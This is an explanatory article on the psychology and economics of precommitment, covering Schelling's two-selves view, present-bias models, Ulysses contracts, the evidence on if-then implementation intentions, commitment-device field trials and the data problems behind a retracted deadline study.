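# Implementation intentions and commitment devices: the psychology of precommitment

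## Why people make rules for their later selves

Precommitment means acting now to settle or constrain what one will do later. Examples include putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom and deciding in advance when to give up on a venture. Psychologists and economists have studied it largely because plain resolutions fail so often.

Maria, an invented example, writes a paid newsletter in the evenings. In January she resolves to close it if it has fewer than 500 subscribers at the end of June. It has 340 by then, but she is still writing it in September.

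Maria may have forgotten her resolution, or never got started. Perhaps the last day of June was busy, she had set no time for counting subscribers, and she kept putting off the awkward email to her readers. In that case she still wanted in June what she had wanted in January, and a well-placed prompt might have been enough. But she may instead have counted the subscribers, remembered her resolution, and no longer wanted to keep it. A prompt would then only have reminded her of a plan she had rejected.

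For forgetting and not starting, psychologists recommend the implementation intention, an if-then plan of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y". It ties the act to a cue, whereas a goal intention ("I intend to achieve Z") specifies no time, place or method. For a change of preference, the remedy is a commitment device, which alters what the later self can do or how difficult or expensive it is. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, define it as an arrangement a person enters into to help carry out a plan "that would otherwise be difficult due to personal conflict". Their definition depends partly on motive, so a season ticket to the opera may count if the buyer wants to push herself into going, but not if she wants to keep her husband away from the football.

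Bryan and colleagues also collected figures on failure. In a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, 52 percent were confident of success, but only 12 percent succeeded. In 2006, about 44 percent of adult American smokers stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only an estimated 4 to 7 percent of attempts succeed. These figures do not show how many people forgot and how many changed their minds, though forgetting probably explains little of the failure to quit smoking. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, describes a man who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal and swears never to smoke again. Three hours later, though he remembers his vow, he is out looking for a shop that is still open.

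### Schelling's two selves

Thomas Schelling, an American economist and later a Nobel laureate, came to study self-control through his Cold War work on bargaining, according to *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024). In the 1950s he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up room to manoeuvre. For example, a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can get it for $16,000 if he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Between 1976 and 1982 Schelling sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse and habitual behaviour, where, by Fontaine's account, he applied the same tactics to self-control, with a person's own self at another time as the opponent.

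Schelling gave an example from his own childhood. After seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He was warm when he made that decision at bedtime. When he woke up cold in the night, he cursed his earlier self and resolved to put the blanket back the next night. But by the next bedtime he was warm again, and he left it off.

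Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguished wanting different things at different times from being in conflict with oneself. A traveller who expects to want the late film tonight normally makes sure that her hotel room has a television, because she treats her later wish as the one that counts. A troubled traveller expects the same wish but wants to frustrate it, so she asks for a room without a television and might even pay extra. Economists usually assume that a kind of manager inside the person weighs these passing wants fairly against one another. Schelling thought that no such manager exists in the troubled cases, where the selves take turns in command and can hardly bargain because they are never present together. He insisted only that people act *as if* they had two selves, though he came to wonder whether the literal version was so absurd.

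If the later self is like another person, then the familiar ways of managing other people should work on it. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, listed the tactics:

- Put the act out of reach: give a friend the car keys or throw them into the darkness, keep no liquor or sleeping pills in the house, have someone leave you at a cheap motel for eight hours of work.
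- Change the price: owe $100 to a political candidate you despise for any cigarette smoked without a day's notice.
- Change the occasion: shop for food straight after breakfast, order lunch in advance, avoid the coffee or alcohol that makes a cigarette irresistible.
- Bring in other people, as partners or as watchers.
- Impose a delay, since the crisis may pass before the time is up.

Schelling knew of people who used the delay tactic by allowing themselves to smoke whenever they liked, provided they gave several hours' notice. They seldom gave notice, and when they did, they almost always withdrew it before the time ran out. He admitted that he could not say how to describe this collusion between a person's selves. The rule works by giving people time to recover their resolve before they can smoke.

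The last item on the 1984 list is to set enforceable rules, with "bright lines and clear definitions", and to permit no exceptions. A later self who wants to break a vague rule can look for a reading under which it has not been broken. Schelling had once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. The rule worked well, but it led to tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and on westbound flights across the Atlantic, where the afternoon never ended. He also ate many token sandwiches at the end of a day's skiing to satisfy the rule. A ban on all cigarettes leaves less room for interpretation. So does a fixed starting date, which is part of the appeal of New Year, because on any ordinary Thursday the weekend looks like a better time to begin. Maria's rule was clear in this respect, since 340 is less than 500 on any reading. If her rule had been "Close it if it isn't really working",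 she could have kept going without clearly breaking it.

Clear rules have drawbacks, however. A person who announces a resolution as the supreme test of her character has more to lose if she breaks it, and Schelling thought that failing in January, after a grand New Year launch, was worse than failing in April. A bright line also doesn't reduce the wish to cross it, even for someone who sees it as clearly as Maria did.

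### Present bias

Economists have a compact way to model that wish. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, trace the theory back to Robert Strotz in 1956 and the now standard formula to later work by Phelps and Pollak, Laibson, and O'Donoghue and Rabin. A person at any moment values a course of action at

U = u(now) + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

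where u(now) is the benefit or cost that falls at once, and u₁, u₂ and so on fall one, two or more periods later. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which shrinks value by the same proportion with each period of delay. The factor β, between 0 and 1, applies once to everything that is not now. With β equal to 1 the formula is the textbook one, and the mere passage of time never overturns a plan. With β below 1 the person has present bias: costs and benefits that fall now get extra weight, so preferences can reverse as the moment approaches.

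Suppose Maria loses 6 units of value on the day she closes the newsletter, in refunds and embarrassment, and gains 10 later, in free evenings. Let β be 0.5, ignore other discounting (δ = 1), and count carrying on as zero. In January both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so β shrinks both. Closing is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2, and she plans to close. At the end of June the loss is immediate, so β shrinks only the gain. Closing is now worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so she carries on, even though she has learned nothing new about the newsletter since January.

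If she faces an immediate penalty of 2 for carrying on, then carrying on is worth −2 and closing is still worth −1, so she closes. The timing of the penalty matters as much as its size. A fine of 2 due a month later would count as only 1 on the day, leaving her indifferent.

Whether Maria arranges a penalty depends on what she expects of herself. Economists call a person sophisticated if she foresees her own reversal. A sophisticated Maria knows in January that she will refuse to close in June, so she has a reason to look for a device, even one with drawbacks. A naive Maria has the same β but believes she will act in June as she now prefers, so she sees no use for a penalty and will be surprised by her reversal. The people who most need a device therefore don't always look for one.

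Most people probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated, and those who underestimate their present bias can choose a penalty too small to work. If Maria believes her β is 0.5 when it is really 0.3, she will confidently sign up for the penalty of 2. On the day, closing will be worth −6 + 3 = −3, which is worse than paying the fine, so she will carry on and pay. Bisin and Hyndman cite an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin on unpleasant tasks in which participants foresaw only 10 to 24 percent of their own present bias, which is much closer to naive than to sophisticated.

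The size of β is less certain than the algebra implies. In their own experiment, Bisin and Hyndman paid students to complete tasks by a deadline. Among students who showed present bias when they had a single task, the first estimate of β was about 0.23. The estimate rose to about 0.62 when the analysis used attempts at the task instead of completions, because some of the apparent present bias was overconfidence and poor forecasting. At 0.62, Maria would close her newsletter without a penalty. Among students with several similar tasks, the estimated bias vanished, yet many still chose binding deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that these students underestimated their self-control, which is also a form of naivety.

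Schelling doubted that discounting was a complete explanation. Explaining why someone furiously scratches his hives would require a discount rate of 100 percent an hour, or a minute. He thought it more natural to say that such a person is not considering the future at all. The man who resolves in December to run three miles before breakfast may just have forgotten how disagreeable it is, rather than being unusually far-sighted.

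### Which self should win

That last possibility complicates the assumption that the earlier self is the wise one. The usual example of precommitment encourages this assumption. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

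The social theorist Jon Elster made the Ulysses story a standard reference in this field with his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As Schelling reports it, Elster observed that typically only one of the selves plans ahead and arranges to restrain the other, while the other cares only about the current episode. Elster took this asymmetry as a reason to call the planner the authentic self. Later, in the chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (online edition, 2009), he set out several reasons for self-binding. People may want to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences, or time-inconsistency, which includes present bias. They do this by removing options, making them costlier or slower to obtain, or keeping themselves ignorant that the options exist.

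Schelling was less sure that the planner deserves to win. Some cases are easy, such as the drinker who turns vicious and is miserable about it for days. But he hesitated over which self to support when people who starve themselves out of vanity occasionally decide to have a good meal in good company. His hardest case is Captain Ahab, held down by his sailors while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought it obvious that they should go on, since in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. Then he noticed that he was judging this in comfort, without facing the iron. He decided that he had no way to weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it made possible, and that favouring the Ahab who wants to live was only taking sides. He concluded that both selves may be authentic, in which case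 the problem is how to treat them fairly.

In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) note that behavioural economists typically judge a person's welfare by the preferences of the earliest self, which critics consider unfair to the later selves. They narrow this dispute by showing that when a problem has enough successive selves, sometimes as few as three, the earliest self's standard is consistent with one that takes every self into account.

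Bryan and colleagues object that people may know less when they make a rule than when they have to follow it. For rules about quitting, this is probably the more serious objection. They imagine a runner, Rachel, who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile run. If she judges the costs and benefits correctly in advance, and the sum is large enough to keep her running, the contract helps her. But at mile seven she knows how her legs feel, while she may have signed the contract with only a faded memory of pain. Her two choices contradict each other, and the choices alone don't show which was better informed. Maria, likewise, may know things about her newsletter in June that she could not have known in January.

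In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold them to a present choice even if they later object. The psychiatric version is an advance directive in which a patient who has been through episodes of illness, and expects to refuse treatment in the next one, authorises a psychiatrist to commit and treat them anyway. Schelling, drawing on Rebecca Dresser's 1982 legal analysis, called the proposal in some ways "the epitome of our subject".

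The main objection to a Ulysses contract is that it lets doctors confine a patient who is explicitly refusing at the time. Dresser's analysis found that it affected a range of constitutional rights, from the right to travel to the ban on involuntary servitude, and that what was best for these patients might conflict with much broader principles. Defenders reply that the patient foresaw this refusal and authorized others to disregard it, so obeying the refusal would override the patient's earlier wishes. Schelling argued more broadly that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, which the law already grants to anyone who signs a contract with another person. American law as he described it in 1982 did not enforce promises made to oneself. If Dr Jekyll asked to be confined and Mr Hyde then demanded to leave, Hyde had to be released.

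The reply is strong when the refusal is plainly a symptom the patient predicted. It is weaker if the patient has changed their mind for good reasons or signed under pressure. Schelling worried most about pressure, and cited a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. He suggested that someone should at least check what a bound person is screaming about before deciding to ignore it. He also wanted people whose circumstances had changed to have a way out that the self they had meant to restrain could not use, but he did not claim to know how to design one.

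## If-then plans: how they work and how well

Peter Gollwitzer, a psychologist at New York University, introduced the term implementation intention in 1993. He wanted to help people who choose a goal but don't act on it, and he doubted that trying harder was the answer. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that strengthening people's intention to reach a goal only slightly raises their chance of success, as Gollwitzer notes in *Weakness of the will* (2014).

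A useful if-then plan serves a goal the person already has, and it names a cue they will recognise and a response they can carry out. Gollwitzer's example is a writer who plans to start the second section of a paper as soon as she has finished the first. She can hardly miss the cue, and she can begin the response at once. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, an online glossary entry, gives a vague counterpart: "If I have time, then I will study." This plan follows the if-then form, but the student must still judge whether she has time, which is the decision she was trying to settle in advance.

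In January, Maria could have made a plan for counting her subscribers: "If I finish breakfast on 30 June, then I will open the subscriber page and write down the number." That would have helped if she missed the count because she was busy that day. The cue in her plan is an opportunity to act, but according to *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021), a cue can also be an obstacle, and the response can be a thought or a feeling, such as keeping calm.

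### How a cue triggers an action

According to Gollwitzer's theory, choosing a cue keeps it active in memory, so the person notices it more readily. In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe a 1999 test of this by Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden. All participants had the goal of redeeming a coupon on their way through a cafeteria to the exit, and all learned which landmarks to expect. Half of them turned this information into an if-then plan. Before setting off, everyone had to decide as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. The planners recognised words connected with the cue faster than the others did, and they redeemed the coupon more often. The faster recognition statistically explained the link between planning and redeeming the coupon.

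The plan also ties the cue to a response, which should start quickly when the cue appears. In the third experiment in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997), participants watched a video of someone defending discrimination against foreigners in Germany. All had the goal of arguing back. Those who had also planned how to do so began their counterarguments sooner, and their arguments were no worse.

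Starting the response should take little effort too. Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) had people press a button whenever a number, but not a letter, appeared on a screen while they worked on another task, such as memorising material. Some participants also planned to press especially fast for the number 3. These planners reacted faster to the 3, and making the other task harder did not reduce their advantage, which suggests that the planned response needed little attention.

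Finally, the person should not need to decide again. Bayer and colleagues asked participants to sort figures into round and angular ones. Some participants planned to press the right-hand button particularly fast if they saw a triangle. Before some of the figures, the experimenters flashed a triangle too briefly for anyone to see it consciously. Participants with the plan then responded faster to angular figures but not to round ones. Participants with a goal but no plan showed no such effect.

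Gollwitzer calls this "strategic automaticity". The person makes one deliberate decision in advance and then behaves much as if she had a habit, without the months of repetition a habit requires. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory tasks with responses as simple as pressing a button. It is good evidence that a cue can trigger a planned act, but much weaker evidence that a plan will keep someone going through a long or unpleasant task.

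The response also depends on the strength of the person's goal, so it is not entirely automatic. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005), in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions*, asked 85 British students how many hours they intended to study in the coming week. Half of them, chosen at random, then wrote down where and when they would study. Over that week, planning increased studying only among students with strong goal intentions.

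Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer describe experiments by Legrand and colleagues (2017) in which acting on a plan had an unpleasant consequence. Students had to pick a correct card as quickly as possible, but picking the card that appeared first led to either a burst of white noise or a loss of money. When the consequence was noise, students with only a goal went from choosing that card 74 percent of the time in the first quarter of the experiment to 60 percent in the last, while those with an if-then plan went only from 72 to 70 percent. When the consequence was losing money, students with a plan dropped from 72 to 31 percent, an even steeper fall than in the goal-only group. An if-then plan can therefore keep someone acting despite a minor annoyance, but it doesn't bind a person who has come to think the consequences are too bad.

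### Two early field experiments

A week before Christmas, Gollwitzer and Brandstatter approached 86 students around the University of Munich and asked them to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve. The students were to write it in the two days after Christmas Eve and post it back. Half of them also chose a time and place for writing, such as right after breakfast in a quiet corner of the living room, pictured the scene, and silently committed themselves to it.

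Among the students whose reports came back, 71 percent of those who had made a plan wrote their reports on time, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. Postmarks supported the dates students gave. Ten of the twelve planners who wrote on time did so on the day they had chosen, which fits the idea that the cue prompted them to write.

These percentages describe only the 36 students who returned a report that the researchers could match to a group. Of these, 12 of 17 planners and 6 of 19 others wrote theirs on time. Planning did not significantly increase the number of reports sent. If the 86 students recruited were split evenly, about 28 percent of all planners and 14 percent of all the others sent in a report written on time. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size in such a small sample. The study is better evidence that planning gets people to do sooner what they would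 have done anyway than that it doubles the number who do it.

Sheeran and Orbell (2000) used a firmer outcome measure, attendance for cervical screening as recorded in medical records. They asked women at a rural English medical practice to specify when, where and how they would make an appointment. Within three months, 92 percent of these women had attended, compared with 69 percent of the women who made no such plan. But only 114 women took part, about half of those who received the questionnaire, and The Behavioral Scientist notes that both groups were already highly motivated. Planning helped women who wanted to be screened to get an appointment, but the study provides little evidence about women who were reluctant to go.

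### What the meta-analyses found

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants. People who had a goal intention and an if-then plan did better than people who had only the goal intention, with an average effect size of d = 0.65.

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means that the average planner does better than about 74 percent of people without a plan. For an act that people either perform or don't, the same d means that if 50 percent of people without a plan perform it, roughly 74 percent of planners do.

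Some later papers give the 2006 result as 0.61 instead of 0.65. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) still reported 0.65, but Gollwitzer wrote 0.61 in 2014 and in *Setting One's Mind on Action* (2015), without explaining the change. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer report 0.61 as the 2006 figure for a subset of 20 tests about seizing an opportunity to act. The smaller number may have been taken from that subset, though nobody has confirmed this. The difference is too small to matter in practice.

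*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) is a much larger revision, covering 642 tests. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the type of outcome. The effect was smallest for changes in behaviour, which matter most to someone trying to keep a resolution. Effects were larger when people were highly motivated. Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a design consultant's guide, gives the figures for two other conditions. Plans in a true if-then format had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.29 for other formats, and plans that people had rehearsed at least once had an average effect of 0.45, against 0.33 without rehearsal. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gaps.

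Publication bias is a reason to suspect that even these averages are too high. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and researchers often leave disappointing ones unpublished. In a 2006 comparison, published and unpublished studies had almost the same average effect, 0.65 and 0.67. That is only mildly reassuring, because analysts can include only the unpublished studies they find.

In the 642-test analysis, Sheeran and colleagues found strong evidence of publication bias and tried two corrections. Trim-and-fill checks whether small studies scatter evenly around the average and adds estimates for any with poor results that appear to be missing. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many models, including some in which statistically significant results are more likely to be published. The table shows how much the results of the two corrections differ. Its last column converts each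 d, assuming an act that half of people would perform without a plan.

| Estimate | d | Share acting with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 meta-analysis, 94 tests | 0.65 | 74% |
| All 642 tests, uncorrected | 0.36 | 64% |
| Behaviour only, 301 tests, uncorrected | 0.27 | 61% |
| All 642 tests, trim-and-fill | 0.35 | 64% |
| All 642 tests, robust Bayesian | 0.15 | 56% |

The Bayesian estimate has a 95 percent interval of 0.08 to 0.22, which still suggests a real benefit. It probably deserves more weight than the trim-and-fill correction, which tends to be too small when journals select for statistical significance. The Bayesian estimate covers every type of outcome, and behaviour showed the smallest effect before correction, so the corrected figure for behaviour alone could be below 0.15.

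Children seem to benefit about as much as adults do on the uncorrected average. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026), a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 12,957 participants, found an effect of 0.31 on a nearly identical scale. Results varied considerably between studies, and effects were stronger for younger children, who have more trouble regulating themselves.

### Why field trials find less

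Large field trials, which usually use official records to measure what people did, have found small effects or none. Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, and then what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 percent among people assigned to these calls and 42.9 percent among people who got no call.

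*Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) tested whether mailed planning prompts increased flu vaccination. A large firm sent its employees reminders listing the times and places of free flu-shot clinics, and 33.1 percent of those who got the plain reminder had the shot. Adding a space to write down a date raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Asking for both a date and a time raised it by a statistically significant 4.2 points.

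Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, had 877 members of a private gym either choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks or record their exercise over the previous two. The plans did not increase attendance, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

Part of the gap exists because many of the Pennsylvania voters did not pick up the phone and so never received the prompts. Adjusting for that, The Behavioral Scientist reports an effect of 4.1 points among voters whom callers reached, and 9.1 points in households with a single eligible voter. But missed prompts can't explain the gym result, because most of those members filled in their plans, and most thought planning was helpful.

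The measured effect of planning also depends on the comparison group. Every employee in the flu-shot trial got a letter with the clinic times, which may have had some of the same effect as a plan and so made planning look less effective. In Pennsylvania, the comparison group got no call, so the estimate includes any effect a plain reminder would have had and could overstate the benefit of planning.

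These prompts did not ask for a true if-then sentence either. Wording may explain some of the shortfall, and the flu-shot results suggest that a more specific prompt works better. But the women in the screening study also wrote down only when, where and how they would make their appointments, and their attendance was 23 points higher.

A better explanation is that planning removes some obstacles, such as forgetting, but not others. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer cite a 1997 study of breast self-examination in which 64 percent of women with a plan examined themselves, against 14 percent of the control group. Of the control women who had not done it, 70 percent said they forgot. A gym member who stays home on a wet evening probably has not forgotten about the gym. She may prefer the sofa at that moment because of present bias, and a note of when she meant to go does not reduce the effort of going.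 A gym plan also has to work for two weeks as schedules change, whereas a flu shot takes one visit.

The early estimates were probably also too high, and correcting them closes much of the gap. Converted to the same scale, the flu-shot result for a date and time is a d of about 0.1, as is the Pennsylvania result among people who took the call. Both fall inside the bias-corrected interval of 0.08 to 0.22, while the screening study comes to about 0.9. In 2014, Gollwitzer listed the flu-shot and voting trials among the evidence that if-then plans help people remember to act. The trials support him on the direction of the effect, but they suggest that someone who sends planning prompts to a large group should expect to raise the share who act by a few percentage points. That may still be worthwhile when the prompt costs almost nothing.

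The theory's main proponents still view if-then plans favourably. In *Psychology of Planning*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025) point to positive effects on thinking, feeling and acting. But much of their attention has moved to which people, goals and features of a plan make the effect larger, and what kind of planning keeps people both persistent and flexible.

### Responding to the wrong cue

If-then plans raise a concern about flexibility because a response that starts without a fresh decision can start in the wrong situation. Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues (2018), in *More than planned*, tested this in three experiments with geometric figures. In the third, participants had to press one key for empty rectangles and filled triangles, and another for filled rectangles and empty triangles. Some had only the goal of sorting a particular figure, such as an empty square, as fast as possible.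 Others planned to press the correct key as quickly as possible if they saw that figure.

The planners were faster on the figure they had planned for and on similar figures that needed the same key. But they made more errors than the goal-only group when a similar figure needed the other key. They also made more errors on differently shaped figures that needed the planned key, so the plan seems to have made them worse at recognizing other occasions for the same response.

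The evidence is not strong. The differences between planners and the goal-only group were clearly significant only in this third experiment, which had 80 usable participants and the hardest task. The first experiment gave weak evidence of the same spreading of the response, and the second, with 61 participants, was inconclusive. In an earlier experiment, Webb and Sheeran (2004) found that planners detected their cue better without responding more often to similar but wrong ones.

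A plan's effect can also spread usefully to situations the plan doesn't cover. Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer describe a driving-simulator study in which Brewster and colleagues had motorists form plans to avoid speeding. A plan for the moment after being stuck behind a slow vehicle also helped after a stop in stationary traffic, which the drivers had not planned for.

Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues think that harmful mistakes are unlikely in many everyday settings. Someone who plans to buy healthy food at the grocery store loses nothing by doing the same at the market. But a driver who has planned a new route to work may take it by mistake on a Saturday. He would do better to choose a cue that doesn't occur at weekends than to write exceptions into the plan, because other experiments suggest that plans with several responses work less well.

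## Commitment devices: penalties, locked savings and deadlines

A plan to visit the gym does little for someone who, when the time comes, would rather stay home. She may need a commitment device instead. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2010), a review of the evidence, distinguishes hard commitments, which carry real penalties for failure, such as lost money, from soft ones, which have only psychological consequences. A savings account that forfeits its interest if the saver misses a monthly deposit is hard. A separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, because the only penalty for spending the money on something else is guilt. Many devices fall between the two.

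In the 2009 draft of their review, Bryan and colleagues concluded that people want commitment devices and that the devices can change behaviour. They were less sure why soft commitments work, since a mere label makes no difference in standard economic models. One of their examples is Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Employees can leave by filling in a form, but at one firm only 3 of 162 had done so before their second rise. The plan uses inertia, because people who kept putting off saving now put off cancelling. But employees chose whether to join, so those who did may simply have been keener to save than their colleagues.

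The reviewers also thought it unclear whether hard commitments leave people better off, especially people who misjudge themselves.

### Three trials in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of a rural bank an account that locked their money until a date or balance they chose. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so savers earned nothing extra for giving up access to their money. The bank would release the money early only to someone who produced a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member or proof of moving away. This rule partly solves Schelling's problem of designing an exit that the restrained self cannot use, because someone who simply wants to spend the money is unlikely to have any of these documents.

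In the second trial, by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), a bank offered smokers an account where they could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, let people choose their own penalty. Working with another rural bank, she gave 913 people a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account. She then offered a randomly chosen half of them an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty for default. She offered another quarter a locked account like the one in the first trial, and made the rest no further offer. If savers with the regular-deposit account fell more than two deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest of the money.

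The table gives the results. The effects are averages over everyone who received the offer, including those who declined it.

| Contract | Took it up | Average effect of the offer | Follow-through among takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (2006) | 28% | 411 pesos more saved after a year | 50% made a deposit after the first |
| Smoking contract (2010) | 11% | 3 percentage points more quit | 34% passed the test |
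| Instalment savings (2018) | 27% | 429 pesos more saved by the goal date | 45% completed the plan |
| Locked savings (2018) | 42% | 148 pesos more saved by the goal date | 21% made a deposit after the first |

All four offers helped on average, but a minority of clients accounted for much of the benefit. In the first trial, 62 people locked their savings until they reached a chosen balance, and only six had reached it a year later.

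The smoking contract raised quit rates, but most of the smokers who signed it still failed to quit. If the offer affected only the smokers who signed, about 27 in every 100 signers quit because of the contract (3 ÷ 0.11). Another seven or so would have passed the test anyway, and 66 failed it, losing an average of 277 pesos. The benefit seems to have lasted for those who quit, since Bryan and colleagues report that the effect held up in a second test, six months after the smokers could withdraw their money.

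John argues that many of her clients chose penalties that were too small. The clients who defaulted lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after clients opened their accounts, and most clients either stopped then or completed the plan in full. If bad luck were the main cause, people would have dropped out at many different points. They seem instead to have underestimated their present bias, as Maria does when she believes her β is 0.5 and it is 0.3. Clients who seemed more aware of their own present bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

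Branch and Mosenkis (2022) note in *Do You Know Your Future Self?* that in many studies of commitment devices, more than half of the adopters failed to follow through. Breaking a contract is not always a net loss, since someone may gain from having tried. Branch and Mosenkis also suggest that commitments may be better at protecting an existing standard than at pushing people to a new one. In their example, a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, workers in India chose a daily output target and earned half the usual rate if they missed it. The workers met their targets 97 percent of the time, but they had set them low, apparently to stop themselves from going home early.

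### Do people really want to be bound?

Laibson (2015), whose work helped establish the standard model of present bias, calls commitment "a problematic prediction" of such models because it is rare in the economy. If present bias is common and people are aware of it, businesses should be selling far more commitment devices than they do. Most evidence of demand for them comes from experiments in which a researcher or a bank made the offer.

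*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) questions whether people who accept such an offer want to be bound. The researchers offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Few people can have needed both, so some were probably confused about the offer or wanted to please the person making it. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made members more aware of their self-control problems, which fits John's finding that the more self-aware clients tended to stay away. The gym contracts did increase attendance.

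The best evidence that the demand is real is that some people give up money to be bound, which neither politeness nor confusion easily explains. John's review of earlier studies includes an experiment by Schilbach on heavy drinking, in which 49 percent of participants chose payments that depended on passing an alcohol test when this choice was free. When it cost them money, 32 percent still chose it. In the first savings trial, Ashraf and colleagues found that women whose answers to questions about money showed present bias were more likely to open the locked account. The result for men was similar but not statistically significant. Some of the demand is therefore probably real, but take-up overstates it and is a poor guide to who will benefit.

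### The retracted deadline study

A deadline can also be a commitment device if missing it carries a penalty. The best-known study of self-set deadlines was Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, which *Psychological Science* retracted on 2 September 2026 because of problems with its data. The retracted paper reported that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties and that these deadlines improve their work, but that people don't set them as well as they could.

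In Study 1 of the retracted paper, 99 professionals on a course at MIT had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines and the other chose its own, with a grade penalty of 1 percent for each day late. The section with imposed deadlines reportedly got better grades. In Study 2, 60 students proofread three texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day they were late. Students with evenly spaced deadlines reportedly did best, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with a single final deadline.

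Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated Study 2 with 124 participants. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The original instructions were no longer available, so they rebuilt the task as an online exercise, using the same generator of meaningless postmodern prose and planting 100 errors in each text. They also doubled the payments and penalties. They randomly assigned participants to evenly spaced deadlines, a single final deadline or the option of setting their own.

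About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, on average roughly 12, 8 and 4 days before the final date. But the deadlines had no detectable effect on the number of errors found, days late or pay. The version published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026 calls the effect on all three "negligible". Many participants dropped out, and only about four in ten submitted all three texts. The results were no different among these people alone, and an almost identical experiment a year earlier had also found no benefit.

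With about 40 people in each group, the replication could have detected effects as large as those in the retracted paper but might have missed a modest benefit. It is also better evidence that people will set deadlines than that they feel a need for them, because inviting people to choose deadlines may suggest that they should, as offering them a gym contract might.

The replication by itself did not show that anything was wrong with the original data. That evidence came from spreadsheets that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006, when he was a graduate student. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, analysed the Study 2 file on their research-integrity blog, Data Colada. They found that:

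- The gap in errors found between evenly spaced deadlines and a single final deadline was d = 2.5. The gap in height between men and women is only about 1.8.
- In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts.
- People who did well on one text were barely more likely to do well on another. In the replication, the same scores were very strongly correlated.
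- Only about 12 percent of participants' estimates of the minutes they had spent were round numbers, which is close to chance. In the replication, 85 percent were.

In *Part 2*, Simonsohn and colleagues examined the course grades in Study 1. In the section with imposed deadlines, every final grade matched a simple average of its components. In the other section, this was true for 36 of the 49 students they could check. The remaining 13 grades were off by whole numbers, such as 10 or 20 points, and 12 of these differences favoured the hypothesis that spreading out deadlines improves grades. With the 13 grades recalculated, students who had spread out their own deadlines did significantly worse than those with imposed deadlines, whereas the retracted paper had reported that the two groups did about equally well. The recalculated grades also reproduce a statistic in a 2001 working-paper version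 of the retracted study, which suggests that someone changed the original grades after the paper was first submitted.

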